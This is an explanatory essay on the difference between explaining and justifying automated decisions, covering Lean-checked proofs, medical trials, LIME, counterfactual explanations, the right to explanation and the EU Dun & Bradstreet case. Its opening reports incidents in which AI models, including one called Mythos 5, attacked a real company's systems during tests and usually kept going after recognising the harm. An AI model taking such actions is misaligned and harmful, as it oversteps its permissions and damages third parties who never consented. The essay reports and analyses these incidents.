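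Even a correctly identified cause may leave a lot to chance. In another of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, an internal Anthropic model attacked a real company, recognised its name and stopped. When the researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed down within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. With a fictitious name in place of the real one, it never did. The real name therefore mattered, but it usually wasn't enough. If each stretch of ten steps gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 steps:

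1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49

Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely on most replays.

Replays from a late point are also better at explaining why a model continued than why it began. AISI's summary already described a plan in progress, so its replays can't show why Mythos 5 chose that project. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less frequent, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. This suggests that different factors may matter for starting an attack and for continuing it.

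The replays also do not explain why Mythos 5 responds to evidence as it does. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions help them to complete tasks, but call their evidence indirect. Anthropic can examine the training itself and did so for the earlier Mythos 5 incident. It found examples of biased reasoning in the training runs, but these did not become more frequent as training went on. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

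## The difference between explaining a result and justifying it

If Anthropic had found the single root cause it was looking for, engineers might have used it to prevent another attack, but it would not have settled whether breaking into a real company's systems was wrong. The break-in was wrong because the company had not agreed to take part in a test, and nobody needed to know the root cause to see that.

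Explaining a result and justifying it are largely independent. A complete account of what caused a result does not show that it is right, and people can often show that it is right without knowing how the system reached it. They are not fully independent, because some standards apply to how a decision is made, and because knowing how a system works can be evidence that it will keep working.

### Known causes and an open verdict

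Suppose the bank knows that its three-weight loan scorer gives higher scores to applicants who have lived longer at their address because past borrowers who stayed in one place repaid more often. To conclude that this is acceptable, the bank also needs a premise such as "a lender may use any fact that predicts repayment". A critic can reject that premise and still accept the bank's whole causal explanation.

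Causal facts still matter to a justification, though they can undermine it more easily than they can supply it. For example, if a clerk had swapped two columns in the training records, the bank would lose its reason for trusting that weight.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine an algorithm that ranks patients waiting for a donated organ. It is simple, and anyone can read it. It weighs the accepted factors properly, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Understanding this algorithm would make people trust it less.

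They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action. A *motivating reason* is what moved someone to act, while a *normative reason* counts in favour of the action. In one of their examples, John gives blood because he wants to know whether he has a contagious disease, and the transfusion service will test his donation. This fully explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

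### Proofs that a computer has checked

A mathematical proof can justify a result without explaining how the writer arrived at it. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even because 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). A reader who checks that step knows the claim is true, whether the writer worked it out, copied it or guessed it.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small part of the software, the *kernel*, can check that every step follows from the axioms. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. The release covered 372 problems, but according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it included only ten summaries of the model's reasoning. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) objects to calling even those ten "reasoning traces", because they are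 compressed. For nearly all the results, outsiders therefore don't know how the model found the proof.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, not knowing how the model found it doesn't weaken the proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of them had come with Lean code. The kernel would normally reject a proof with that kind of error.

Lean's kernel can't check whether the code states the theorem that the paper announces. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, therefore recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard reports that 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, and that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers announces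 a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. The Lean check therefore justifies only the corollary, and the full conjecture still depends on the written argument.

The largest test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to check. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* covers Buzzard's four questions about the proof.

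| Buzzard's question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Is the statement the right one? | It uses a one-line definition that was already in Lean's shared library and that Alpöge did not write |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it, and an isolated rebuild at MIT matched byte for byte |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | A separate comparison tool confirmed that it does |
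| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Every version of the kernel accepted it, and it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms |

People could answer all four questions without knowing how Claude found the proof. They did need to trust Lean, which has had bugs. Programmers have written its kernel, the small program that checks proofs, in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. The justification still depends on somebody understanding how the kernel works, but not on anybody understanding how the language model works.

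Mathematicians usually also want a different kind of explanation, of why a theorem is true, and a checked proof can fail to provide it. They can't learn why from 17 million lines that nobody can take in.

### Discovery and justification

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this distinction in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). How someone comes to think of a claim belongs to the *context of discovery*, and the reasons for accepting it belong to the *context of justification*. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses the distinction to explain how scientists can make good use of neural networks they can't interpret. Duede argues that opacity causes trouble mainly when scientists treat a network's output as a finding in its own right. If they use the output only to decide what to investigate, they can justify the eventual finding by other means.

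One of Duede's cases concerns knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature, so they trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance, which suggested that a link existed. They found that three of the measurements mattered most, combined them into a new quantity, the *slope*, and guessed a formula. After they had constructed knots that broke the first guess, they repaired it and proved the result. For some constant *c* and every hyperbolic knot *K* (a large class that includes most simple knots):

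|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj measures how narrow that space gets. The network doesn't appear in the proof, which would be just as valid if the network had been right by luck.

Duede's other case is a network that geophysicists trained to predict where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. The network scored 0.85 on AUC, a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. The team compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in those predictions. Duede describes these quantities as the basis for a better theory. But in 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed in *Nature* that a model with just two adjustable numbers could match the network, which had more than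 13,000. The network's success was therefore less of a clue to new physics than it had seemed. This fits Duede's view that a revised theory has to pass its own tests, but it also shows that an opaque model can mislead scientists about what is worth pursuing.

Opacity matters more when the output is the finding, as when a network predicts the shape of a protein. Duede thinks a record of accurate predictions gives such outputs some support, but usually less than a scientific discipline requires.

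### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine often accepts that kind of record. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing why it works. London argues that patients should also be able to benefit from an accurate but unexplained model if researchers have tested it carefully. Babic and colleagues add the example of paracetamol, which they say patients trust because regulators required trials and because patients believe those regulators care about safety.

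A randomised trial can justify using a treatment even when nobody knows how it works, because the trial assigns patients to the treatment at random. In a large enough trial, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody has thought to measure. If the treated group does better, the treatment is the likely cause.

Relying on a plausible mechanism without a trial can be dangerous. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, expecting this to save lives. The drugs did suppress the beats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of the drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

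The main objection to London's argument is that a trial covers only the conditions it tested. Even within those conditions, rare harms can escape it. If *n* patients take part and none suffers a certain harm, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result is the *p* that solves:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 patients without a case, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Even this limit applies only if future patients resemble those in the trial, so a trial that enrolled only adults gives no limit for children.

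Doctors extend drugs to new groups of patients partly by reasoning about mechanism. If they know that the kidneys clear a drug from the body, they will expect trouble in patients with kidney disease, whom the trial left out. They have less to reason from with an unexplained model. They may not know which differences between hospitals matter, and a developer's update can replace the model that passed the trial. London's argument is therefore strongest for a fixed model that does a narrow task on patients like those in the test, and weaker for a general-purpose chatbot that people consult about anything.

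### When the process itself needs justifying

How someone found a proof has no bearing on whether the theorem is true, but some norms for decisions about people apply to how the decision is made. Suppose a loan officer turns down an applicant because of her race, when a fair officer would also have turned her down because her income was too low. She has still suffered discrimination, and to establish that, someone has to find out what caused the officer's decision.

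Being honest about the grounds of a decision also requires knowing what caused it. A bank might publish an excellent case for scoring people on income and missed payments while its model relies mostly on their addresses. The published case would justify a system that the bank isn't using. American administrative law has a rule against something similar. Babic and Cohen (2023) note in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* that a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds that the agency relied on when it acted, even if better ones turn up later.

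Babic and colleagues hold that people affected by automated decisions have a right to a justification, and that an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. One of their examples suggests that the claim is too strong. During a flu outbreak, a hospital treats the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The rule may be defensible if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Nobody can decide whether the rule is justified without knowing which of these causes produced the difference. That requires a causal explanation, though not necessarily a look inside a model.

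Outcomes can also be evidence about a process. Babic and colleagues describe an organ queue with 50 White patients in the first 50 places and 50 Black patients in the next 50, although the Black patients are younger and healthier. They suggest that someone might defend even this queue if a fair lottery had produced it. But a lottery would put all the White patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts:

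1 / C(100, 50) ≈ 1 / (1.01 × 10²⁹)

Here C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose which 50 of the 100 places go to White patients. Anyone who saw such a queue should therefore doubt that a lottery produced it and ask what did.

### The pneumonia model

A system's mechanism can also show whether its success will carry over to new conditions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes the standard example, a project from the 1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

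Another model, made of readable rules, had learned from the same data that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked well.

Invented figures show why that is dangerous. Suppose 10% of all patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma, because they get intensive care. Without it, 20% of them would die. A model that puts their risk at 5% will pass any accuracy test on the hospital's records. But if doctors use it to decide who can go home, the asthma patients will lose their intensive care and their death rate will rise to 20%, making the prediction wrong.

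The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried it had learned other dangerous patterns nobody had noticed. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a type of model that displays the effect of each input as a graph, which experts can inspect and edit. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried.

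Reading the model was not enough to expose the mistake. Someone who saw the rule about asthma but knew nothing about hospitals could have taken it for a medical discovery. To recognise the danger, a reader also had to know how medical care explained those patients' survival.

A trial would probably have found the fault too, if the model's advice had decided which patients went home. Accuracy on old records is a much weaker test than a trial, and London's comparison with medicines doesn't support relying on it alone. But the trial would have found the fault through the deaths of patients with asthma. Reading the rule took very little effort and harmed nobody, which is a good reason to want a readable model even where a trial is possible.

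### Judges and the double standard

People accept decisions from one another without knowing what caused them. In 1929 the American judge Joseph Hutcheson wrote that judges decide by a "hunch" and work out the legal reasons afterwards. Some legal scholars concluded that published opinions are little more than rationalisations. Richard Wasserstrom replied in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) that this confuses discovery with justification. He imagines a scientist who finds a cancer vaccine by drawing chemical combinations out of a hat. If the vaccine works in tests, it would be absurd to reject it because of how it was found. Likewise, readers should judge an opinion by whether its reasons support the ruling, however the judge arrived at it.

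Appeals in American federal courts work similarly. According to Babic and colleagues, the appeal judge checks the trial judge's stated reasons for legal errors, without trying to work out what actually caused the decision. A suspicion that the trial judge favours the police because they used to be a prosecutor doesn't count. Babic and colleagues allow exceptions, such as evidence of a bribe, where the cause of the decision is itself the wrong.

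John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that many calls for transparent AI set a higher standard than people meet. Human brains are opaque too, and judges need not report the psychology behind their rulings, so it may seem unfair to demand the equivalent from a machine. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should give the kind of explanation people give each other, in terms of reasons and aims, and should not have to reveal their internal workings. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagree in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022). They defend a double standard for two kinds of situation, and see consequences for areas such as automated transport.

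There are good reasons to hold AI systems to a higher standard than people in some cases. People can often guess how another person will go wrong, because they make similar mistakes themselves, but few would have guessed that GPT-4 would count to 30 more reliably than to 29. Scale is another reason, as Spain's Supreme Court recognised in the BOSCO case. Engineers can also rerun a model with altered inputs as often as they like, which nobody can do with a judge.

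A higher standard can also do harm, which its defenders should take into account. If a hospital rejects an unexplained model that misses fewer tumours than its radiologists do, some patients will be worse off. Zerilli and colleagues are right that models should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, not with an ideal of full transparency that no one meets.

A judge's published reasons constrain later rulings, even if they weren't what first persuaded the judge. A judge who evicts a tenant because the rent was three months late must treat the next such tenant the same way or say what is different. Most models have no equivalent constraint. When a bank attaches an explanation to a model's output, the model will still score the next applicant with the same weights, whatever the explanation said.

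### Explanations made after the fact

Babic and Cohen's main target is software that produces such explanations automatically. A well-known example is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It leaves the complicated model *f* in place and fits a second, simpler model to its outputs around one case *x*:

explanation(*x*) = the *g* in *G* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π*ₓ*) + Ω(*g*)

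- *G* is the set of simple models allowed, usually ones that add up a weighted list of inputs.
- *L* measures how far *g*'s outputs are from *f*'s, and π*ₓ* makes cases close to *x* count for more.
- Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs that *g* uses.

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants with the formula 1 − (debt − 10)²/100, with debt in thousands, so that moderate debts score highest. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.9. An applicant who owes 18 thousand scores 0.36. Near that point the curve is almost a straight line, falling by 0.16 for each extra thousand of debt, so an explanation based on the line would imply that paying off about 3.4 thousand is enough. That would raise the score only to 0.79, and the bank would refuse again. The applicant needs to pay off more than 4.8 thousand. For someone who owes 5 thousand, the line slopes the other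 way and implies that a little more debt would help. Both lines are accurate for small changes in debt, but the bank based its decisions on the full curve and the 0.9 threshold.

Babic and Cohen object that explanations of this kind are not unique, come after the decision and are not sincere. They are not unique because mathematics doesn't determine the right penalty, measure of closeness or set of simple models. They are not sincere because they don't report what the model did, although lenders may present them as if they did. Babic and Cohen call them "fool's gold" and would prefer developers to use readable models where possible and to be open about any loss of accuracy. At a panel described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Babic compared them to a court clerk's claim that a judge denied a prisoner parole because the prisoner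 was wearing an orange shirt. The claim may fit the data, but it wouldn't help the prisoner.

These complaints apply to approximations. They are weaker against explanations that researchers have tested by intervening on the model, although rival circuits show that these explanations may not be unique either.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that after-the-fact explanations can be valuable in science even though they are approximate. Human experts also give reasons that don't match what they did. Oh cites studies by Bilalić and colleagues, who found that where experts looked often differed from the reasoning they reported. People trust such experts because of their record, and Oh thinks an explanation method can earn trust in the same way. The method has to be accurate within limits that its users state openly, and they have to check what it suggests against real-world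 evidence. Oh concedes that some popular methods have done no better than random guessing and does not defend them.

For instance, a method might indicate that a diagnostic model relies on a certain protein. Biologists can treat this as a hypothesis about the disease and test it in the laboratory. If the hypothesis passes these tests, it doesn't matter much that the explanation simplified the model, because the experiments now support the claim.

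The defence works because the explanation belongs to the context of discovery. A bank could use LIME the same way, to identify possible faults in its model for its engineers to test. But if it copies LIME's output into a refusal letter, it presents a hypothesis as the grounds for its decision, and usually nobody will test that hypothesis. Babic and Cohen's warning therefore applies fully to the letter, even if Oh is right about how explanations are used in the laboratory.

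## What an explanation should give the person affected

Someone whose loan application is rejected may want to qualify next time, get the decision reversed or object to the rule behind it. Each aim requires different information. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) accordingly defines transparency as requiring information that is sufficient for a particular audience and purpose. Philosophers disagree about whether the bank owes the applicant any of this information.

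### The case for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) makes an influential argument that people are owed explanations. It starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that rights are limits on what decision-makers may do. A limit counts as a right if it protects an important interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and has a cost that nobody could reasonably reject. The argument then runs as follows:

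1. People have a weighty interest in *informed self-advocacy* within institutions that have power over them and that they can't avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other information does.
4. The cost of giving explanations is tolerable.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations.

Informed self-advocacy covers having a say in the rules, planning one's life to meet them, and getting mistakes or unfair decisions corrected. Vredenburgh argues that powerful institutions are not fair or legitimate unless people can do these things. For example, punishing someone is legitimate only if they had a chance to obey the rules. The premise also covers private institutions that provide things people can't realistically do without.

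As an example of the threat, Vredenburgh describes a scoring model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to help decide which teachers to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. The argument also applies to bureaucracies with obscure rules, which pose the same threat.

The third premise needs defending because evidence of a mistake might serve the same purpose more easily. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Behm's family needed only that evidence, but Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who loses a job offer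 over a low credit score can't easily object unless they know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness.

A simple explanation may leave out what matters, while a detailed, personal one is expensive to produce and hard to use. Vredenburgh responds that decision-makers owe people a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, plus free help from experts in using it.

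A general description can be enough, as an Australian program for detecting welfare overpayments shows. The program spread people's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest. The program would count 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, and the worker might receive a demand to repay benefits properly claimed while earning nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the program had handled their own files.

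### Objections to the right

In *Explanation and the right to explanation*, Taylor (2024) doubts that automated systems can give people the explanations they want. In a passage quoted on downes.ca, Taylor argues that asking for reasons treats the source of a decision as a rational being, and compares this to asking a cloud why it rained. Taylor would focus instead on the outcomes of automated decisions.

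Vredenburgh can reply that the duty falls on the bank, not the model, because people at the bank chose to use the scorer and can give their reasons. This reply is less convincing if the bank doesn't know what rule its model has learned. The high-level description may then come from a simpler model fitted to the original, the kind of explanation Babic and Cohen call fool's gold.

An audit of outcomes might show that a lender's decisions are good on the whole while one applicant remains stuck with a refusal based on someone else's debts. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, object that judging by outcomes leaves out individuals' agency.

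In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases no such right exists. In their view, the most plausible versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what people value. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar choices in science policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

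Rarity alone doesn't settle the matter. Even if most convictions are sound, defendants have a right to appeal because nobody knows in advance which ones are not. The claim that other remedies work better is harder to answer. If a credit file contains a mistake, showing applicants their files is cheaper and more reliable than explaining their scores. Vredenburgh partly agrees, acknowledging that an explanation can't overturn a decision without an appeals process, and that giving people more routes to a job or a loan is sometimes better because less then depends on each decision.

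### The nearest input that changes the result

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to differ in the input for the result to differ. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2018 that people affected by automated decisions should receive explanations of this kind. In their version, the explanation is the nearest input that changes the output:

*x*′ = the input that minimises *d*(*x*, *x*′), provided that *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

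Here *x* is the applicant's file, *f* gives the lender's decision on a file, and *d* measures how different two files are. The lender can search for *x*′ by running the model on altered files, without knowing how the model works inside.

The refused applicant in the three-weight loan scorer scored 0.6 and needed 1.0. Any of three single changes would have been enough:

| Change | New score | Size in recorded units | Size relative to typical differences |
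|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 40 thousand instead of 30 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| No missed payment instead of one | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Six years at the address instead of two | 1.0 | 4 | 0.8 |

The last column assumes that applicants typically differ by 20 thousand in income, half a missed payment and five years at the address. The missed payment is the smallest change in recorded units, but the income change is the smallest relative to typical differences. If the bank recorded time at the address in decades, the address change would be 0.4, making it the smallest in recorded units. Combined changes also work, such as an income of 35 thousand with four years at the address.

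The bank normally chooses the measure of distance, so it can influence which change the letter reports. For example, it can report income to avoid discussing its address rule. Huang and Grote, following Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, call this kind of selection "explanation hacking".

The choice of which reason to give can determine whether the applicant discovers an error. Suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name, so the correct score is 1.4. If the letter mentions the missed payment, the applicant can spot the mistake immediately. Mentioning income instead would describe the model just as accurately, but the applicant would then try to earn another 10 thousand.

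Counterfactual explanations also don't show whether the rule is justified. It can be true that six years at the address would have brought approval whether the address rule is sensible, arbitrary or illegal. This also doesn't imply that staying at an address makes anyone more likely to repay. Vredenburgh therefore wants people to learn what generally causes the outcome the institution cares about, as well as the rules it applies, so that they can plan. Advice about the model may also become outdated, since the bank could replace the model before the four years are up.

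### Contesting a decision

Researchers use *recourse* to mean help with getting a different result next time. It normally assumes that the original decision was correct. *Contestability* is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision on relevant grounds.

Contesting a decision requires a working procedure as well as information. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. The submissions disagreed about what contestability is, but agreed that it should protect individuals and that it needs the same processes as challenges to human decisions. Those processes are often poor. The paper cites a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision about their content. Many of those who appealed had difficulties, such as finding no instructions or never receiving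 a reply.

Huang and Grote examine how far counterfactuals can help someone who wants a decision revoked. They think the information has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, but doesn't have to prove the error. The most useful counterfactuals for this purpose often involve characteristics that people can't readily change, such as race or age. The same counterfactual will therefore rarely help with recourse, which depends on things people can change.

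Checking for discrimination can require testing many counterfactuals, because characteristics can matter in combination. A candidate who was refused an interview might still have been refused if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but not if she had been a white man. With *n* characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or 1,023 for ten characteristics.

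Recognising a useful counterfactual can also take expertise. If Behm had learned that a better personality score would have got him an interview, he would still have needed to connect the score with his disorder and show that the disorder didn't affect his work. He had received no negative feedback about his behaviour in his earlier jobs since the diagnosis, but another applicant might not have that evidence.

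Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model, with a caseworker's help. This would give the bank less control over which facts people learn. The limit is necessary because answers can reveal the model or other people's data. In the loan scorer, an applicant who knows their score and gets a new one for each question could work out all three weights with three questions. For instance, raising income by one thousand moves the score from 0.6 to 0.64, so the weight on income is 0.04. Caseworkers are expensive, and Huang and Grote don't say how much cost is acceptable, but they warn against treating counterfactuals alone as a cheap solution.

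### Readable rules that make no sense

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, 2018) distinguishes *inscrutable* models, which have too many interacting rules for a person to follow, from *non-intuitive* models, which rely on relationships that don't make sense to people even if they can read the rule. The loan scorer isn't inscrutable, but an applicant may have no idea why years at an address should matter, and the weight of 0.1 doesn't explain why.

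Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document the choices behind a model, including what they set out to predict, which data they used and why. For the scorer, the bank could record why it included the address and whether the pattern holds outside the town where the bank used to lend. An applicant could then dispute the bank's reasons as well as its calculations.

They also argue that people can use their intuitions to judge a model once they have an explanation of it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine how much this can achieve. They trained a decision tree on 1,000 German credit records. It refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get.

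The researchers picked the refused applicant who was closest to approval and deliberately made the tree overcomplicated. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everybody would have been right 70% of the time, but their argument doesn't depend on the tree being typical. The conflict with intuition suggests that the model is wrong somewhere near this applicant, but intuition can mislead. Very high incomes, for example, may go with unstable self-employment and a lower chance of repayment. Even if the model is wrong there, the mistake could be approving the larger loan, in which case the refusal was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for LIME and Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a model's decision almost always stays the same.

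### Evidence that should change a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision under the decision-maker's own standards. One is evidence that the data was incorrect. If the missed payment isn't the applicant's, the bank's model gives a score of 1.4 on the corrected data, and the bank can't defend the refusal without rejecting its own model. To find such mistakes, people need to see the data held about them and try corrected values.

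Another is disagreement between equally good models, called *predictive multiplicity*. Arbitrary choices in training, such as the random seed, can produce models that perform about equally well but disagree about some applicants. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve an applicant whom the other 70 would refuse. The chance that a model picked at random is wrong about this applicant is at least:

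min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3

Seventy of the models produce a refusal and 30 produce an approval, so either 30 or 70 of them are wrong. A chance of error that high is a good reason to review the case, but a weaker reason to approve the loan, because the majority result may be correct.

The third kind is *overruling evidence*, facts that were not in the model's input. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts, and a loan applicant might produce a contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using additional evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the decision-maker uses it as well as possible. Applicants will mostly submit evidence that helps them, so a bank would have to allow for what they leave out.

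An applicant can use all this evidence only to argue that a decision doesn't serve the bank's own aim of lending to people who will repay. It doesn't help someone who accepts that years at an address predict repayment but thinks it unfair to count them. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections to other research on fairness.

### Reasons that people can dispute

According to Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue that being able to explain algorithmic decisions isn't enough to make them legitimate, and that the key requirements are being able to justify and contest them. This leaves more room for objections, because a justification rests on a norm, which an applicant who thinks the address rule is unfair can dispute.

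Henin and Le Métayer also designed Algocate, an interactive tool that generates evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues think its basis in norms is sound but find the tool hard to use, because someone must first write out all the relevant norms in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments.

Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise argue that helping people understand why an algorithm's decision is correct does more for fairness and contestability than opening its inner workings. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) add that decisions need to be justified in the eyes of the people who receive them. The bank would still have to give the reasons it relied on, because otherwise the applicant would be disputing reasons that played no part in the decision.

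### What a decision record must preserve

Brandes's own proposal, from November 2026, concerns what an organisation should write down when it settles an open question. A reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it may be relied on for, work it out again and challenge it. The record must also be true. Brandes derives ten questions from these requirements. For the refused loan, a record might answer them like this:

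| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who? | The applicant claimed to qualify for a loan |
| Why was the claim still open? | Nobody could know in advance whether the applicant would repay |
| What material did the decision use? | Income of 30 thousand, one missed payment, two years at the address |
| Who or what decided? | The bank's scorer, under its lending manager's authority |
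| What was the rule, and how did it apply? | Approve at 1.0 or above; the score was 0.6 |
| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | Refusal of this application only |
| What does the result not establish? | That the applicant would default |
| What must remain true for it to hold? | The missed payment belongs to the applicant |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, using the three weights and the cut-off |
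| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | The lending review office, for errors in the data or the rule |

Such a record would help the applicant whose file contained another customer's missed payment. It would help someone who objects to the address rule less, because the questions cover which rule the bank applied and how, but not why the bank adopted it. The reasons would have to come from the documentation that Selbst and Barocas recommend.

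Software can check only part of a record's quality. The data format Brandes had designed earlier accepted a record even though all 19 fields for answering the ten questions were empty. Stricter checks caught the empty fields, but they could not judge whether an answer was specific enough to use. They also couldn't detect lies. Brandes falsified one record to make a split vote look unanimous, and it passed every check. A record that truthfully described a wrongly applied rule also passed, but a reader could find the mistake by applying the rule again.

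Brandes also examined 25 published statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". None of the statements included where to challenge the decision, but the public database they come from has no field for this. Platforms must give that information to affected users separately. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades.

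## What the law requires to be explained

Laws in Europe and the United States require organisations to explain some of the decisions they make with software, such as refusing a loan. The organisation must give reasons, and in several cases these must be the actual reasons for the decision. The laws rarely entitle the person affected to see code or weights.

### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

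A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. Her case led to the most important European ruling on explanations so far, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the city of Vienna decided that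 the company had already said enough, although it had disclosed nothing more since the ruling. She challenged the city's decision in Vienna's administrative court.

The score the company had sent CK also contradicted the outcome. It suggested very good credit, but the phone company had used an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose. According to the expert, this included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure, and whether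 CK must be able to verify what the company tells her. It also asked what should happen if the information includes trade secrets or other people's data.

### Neither a formula nor every step

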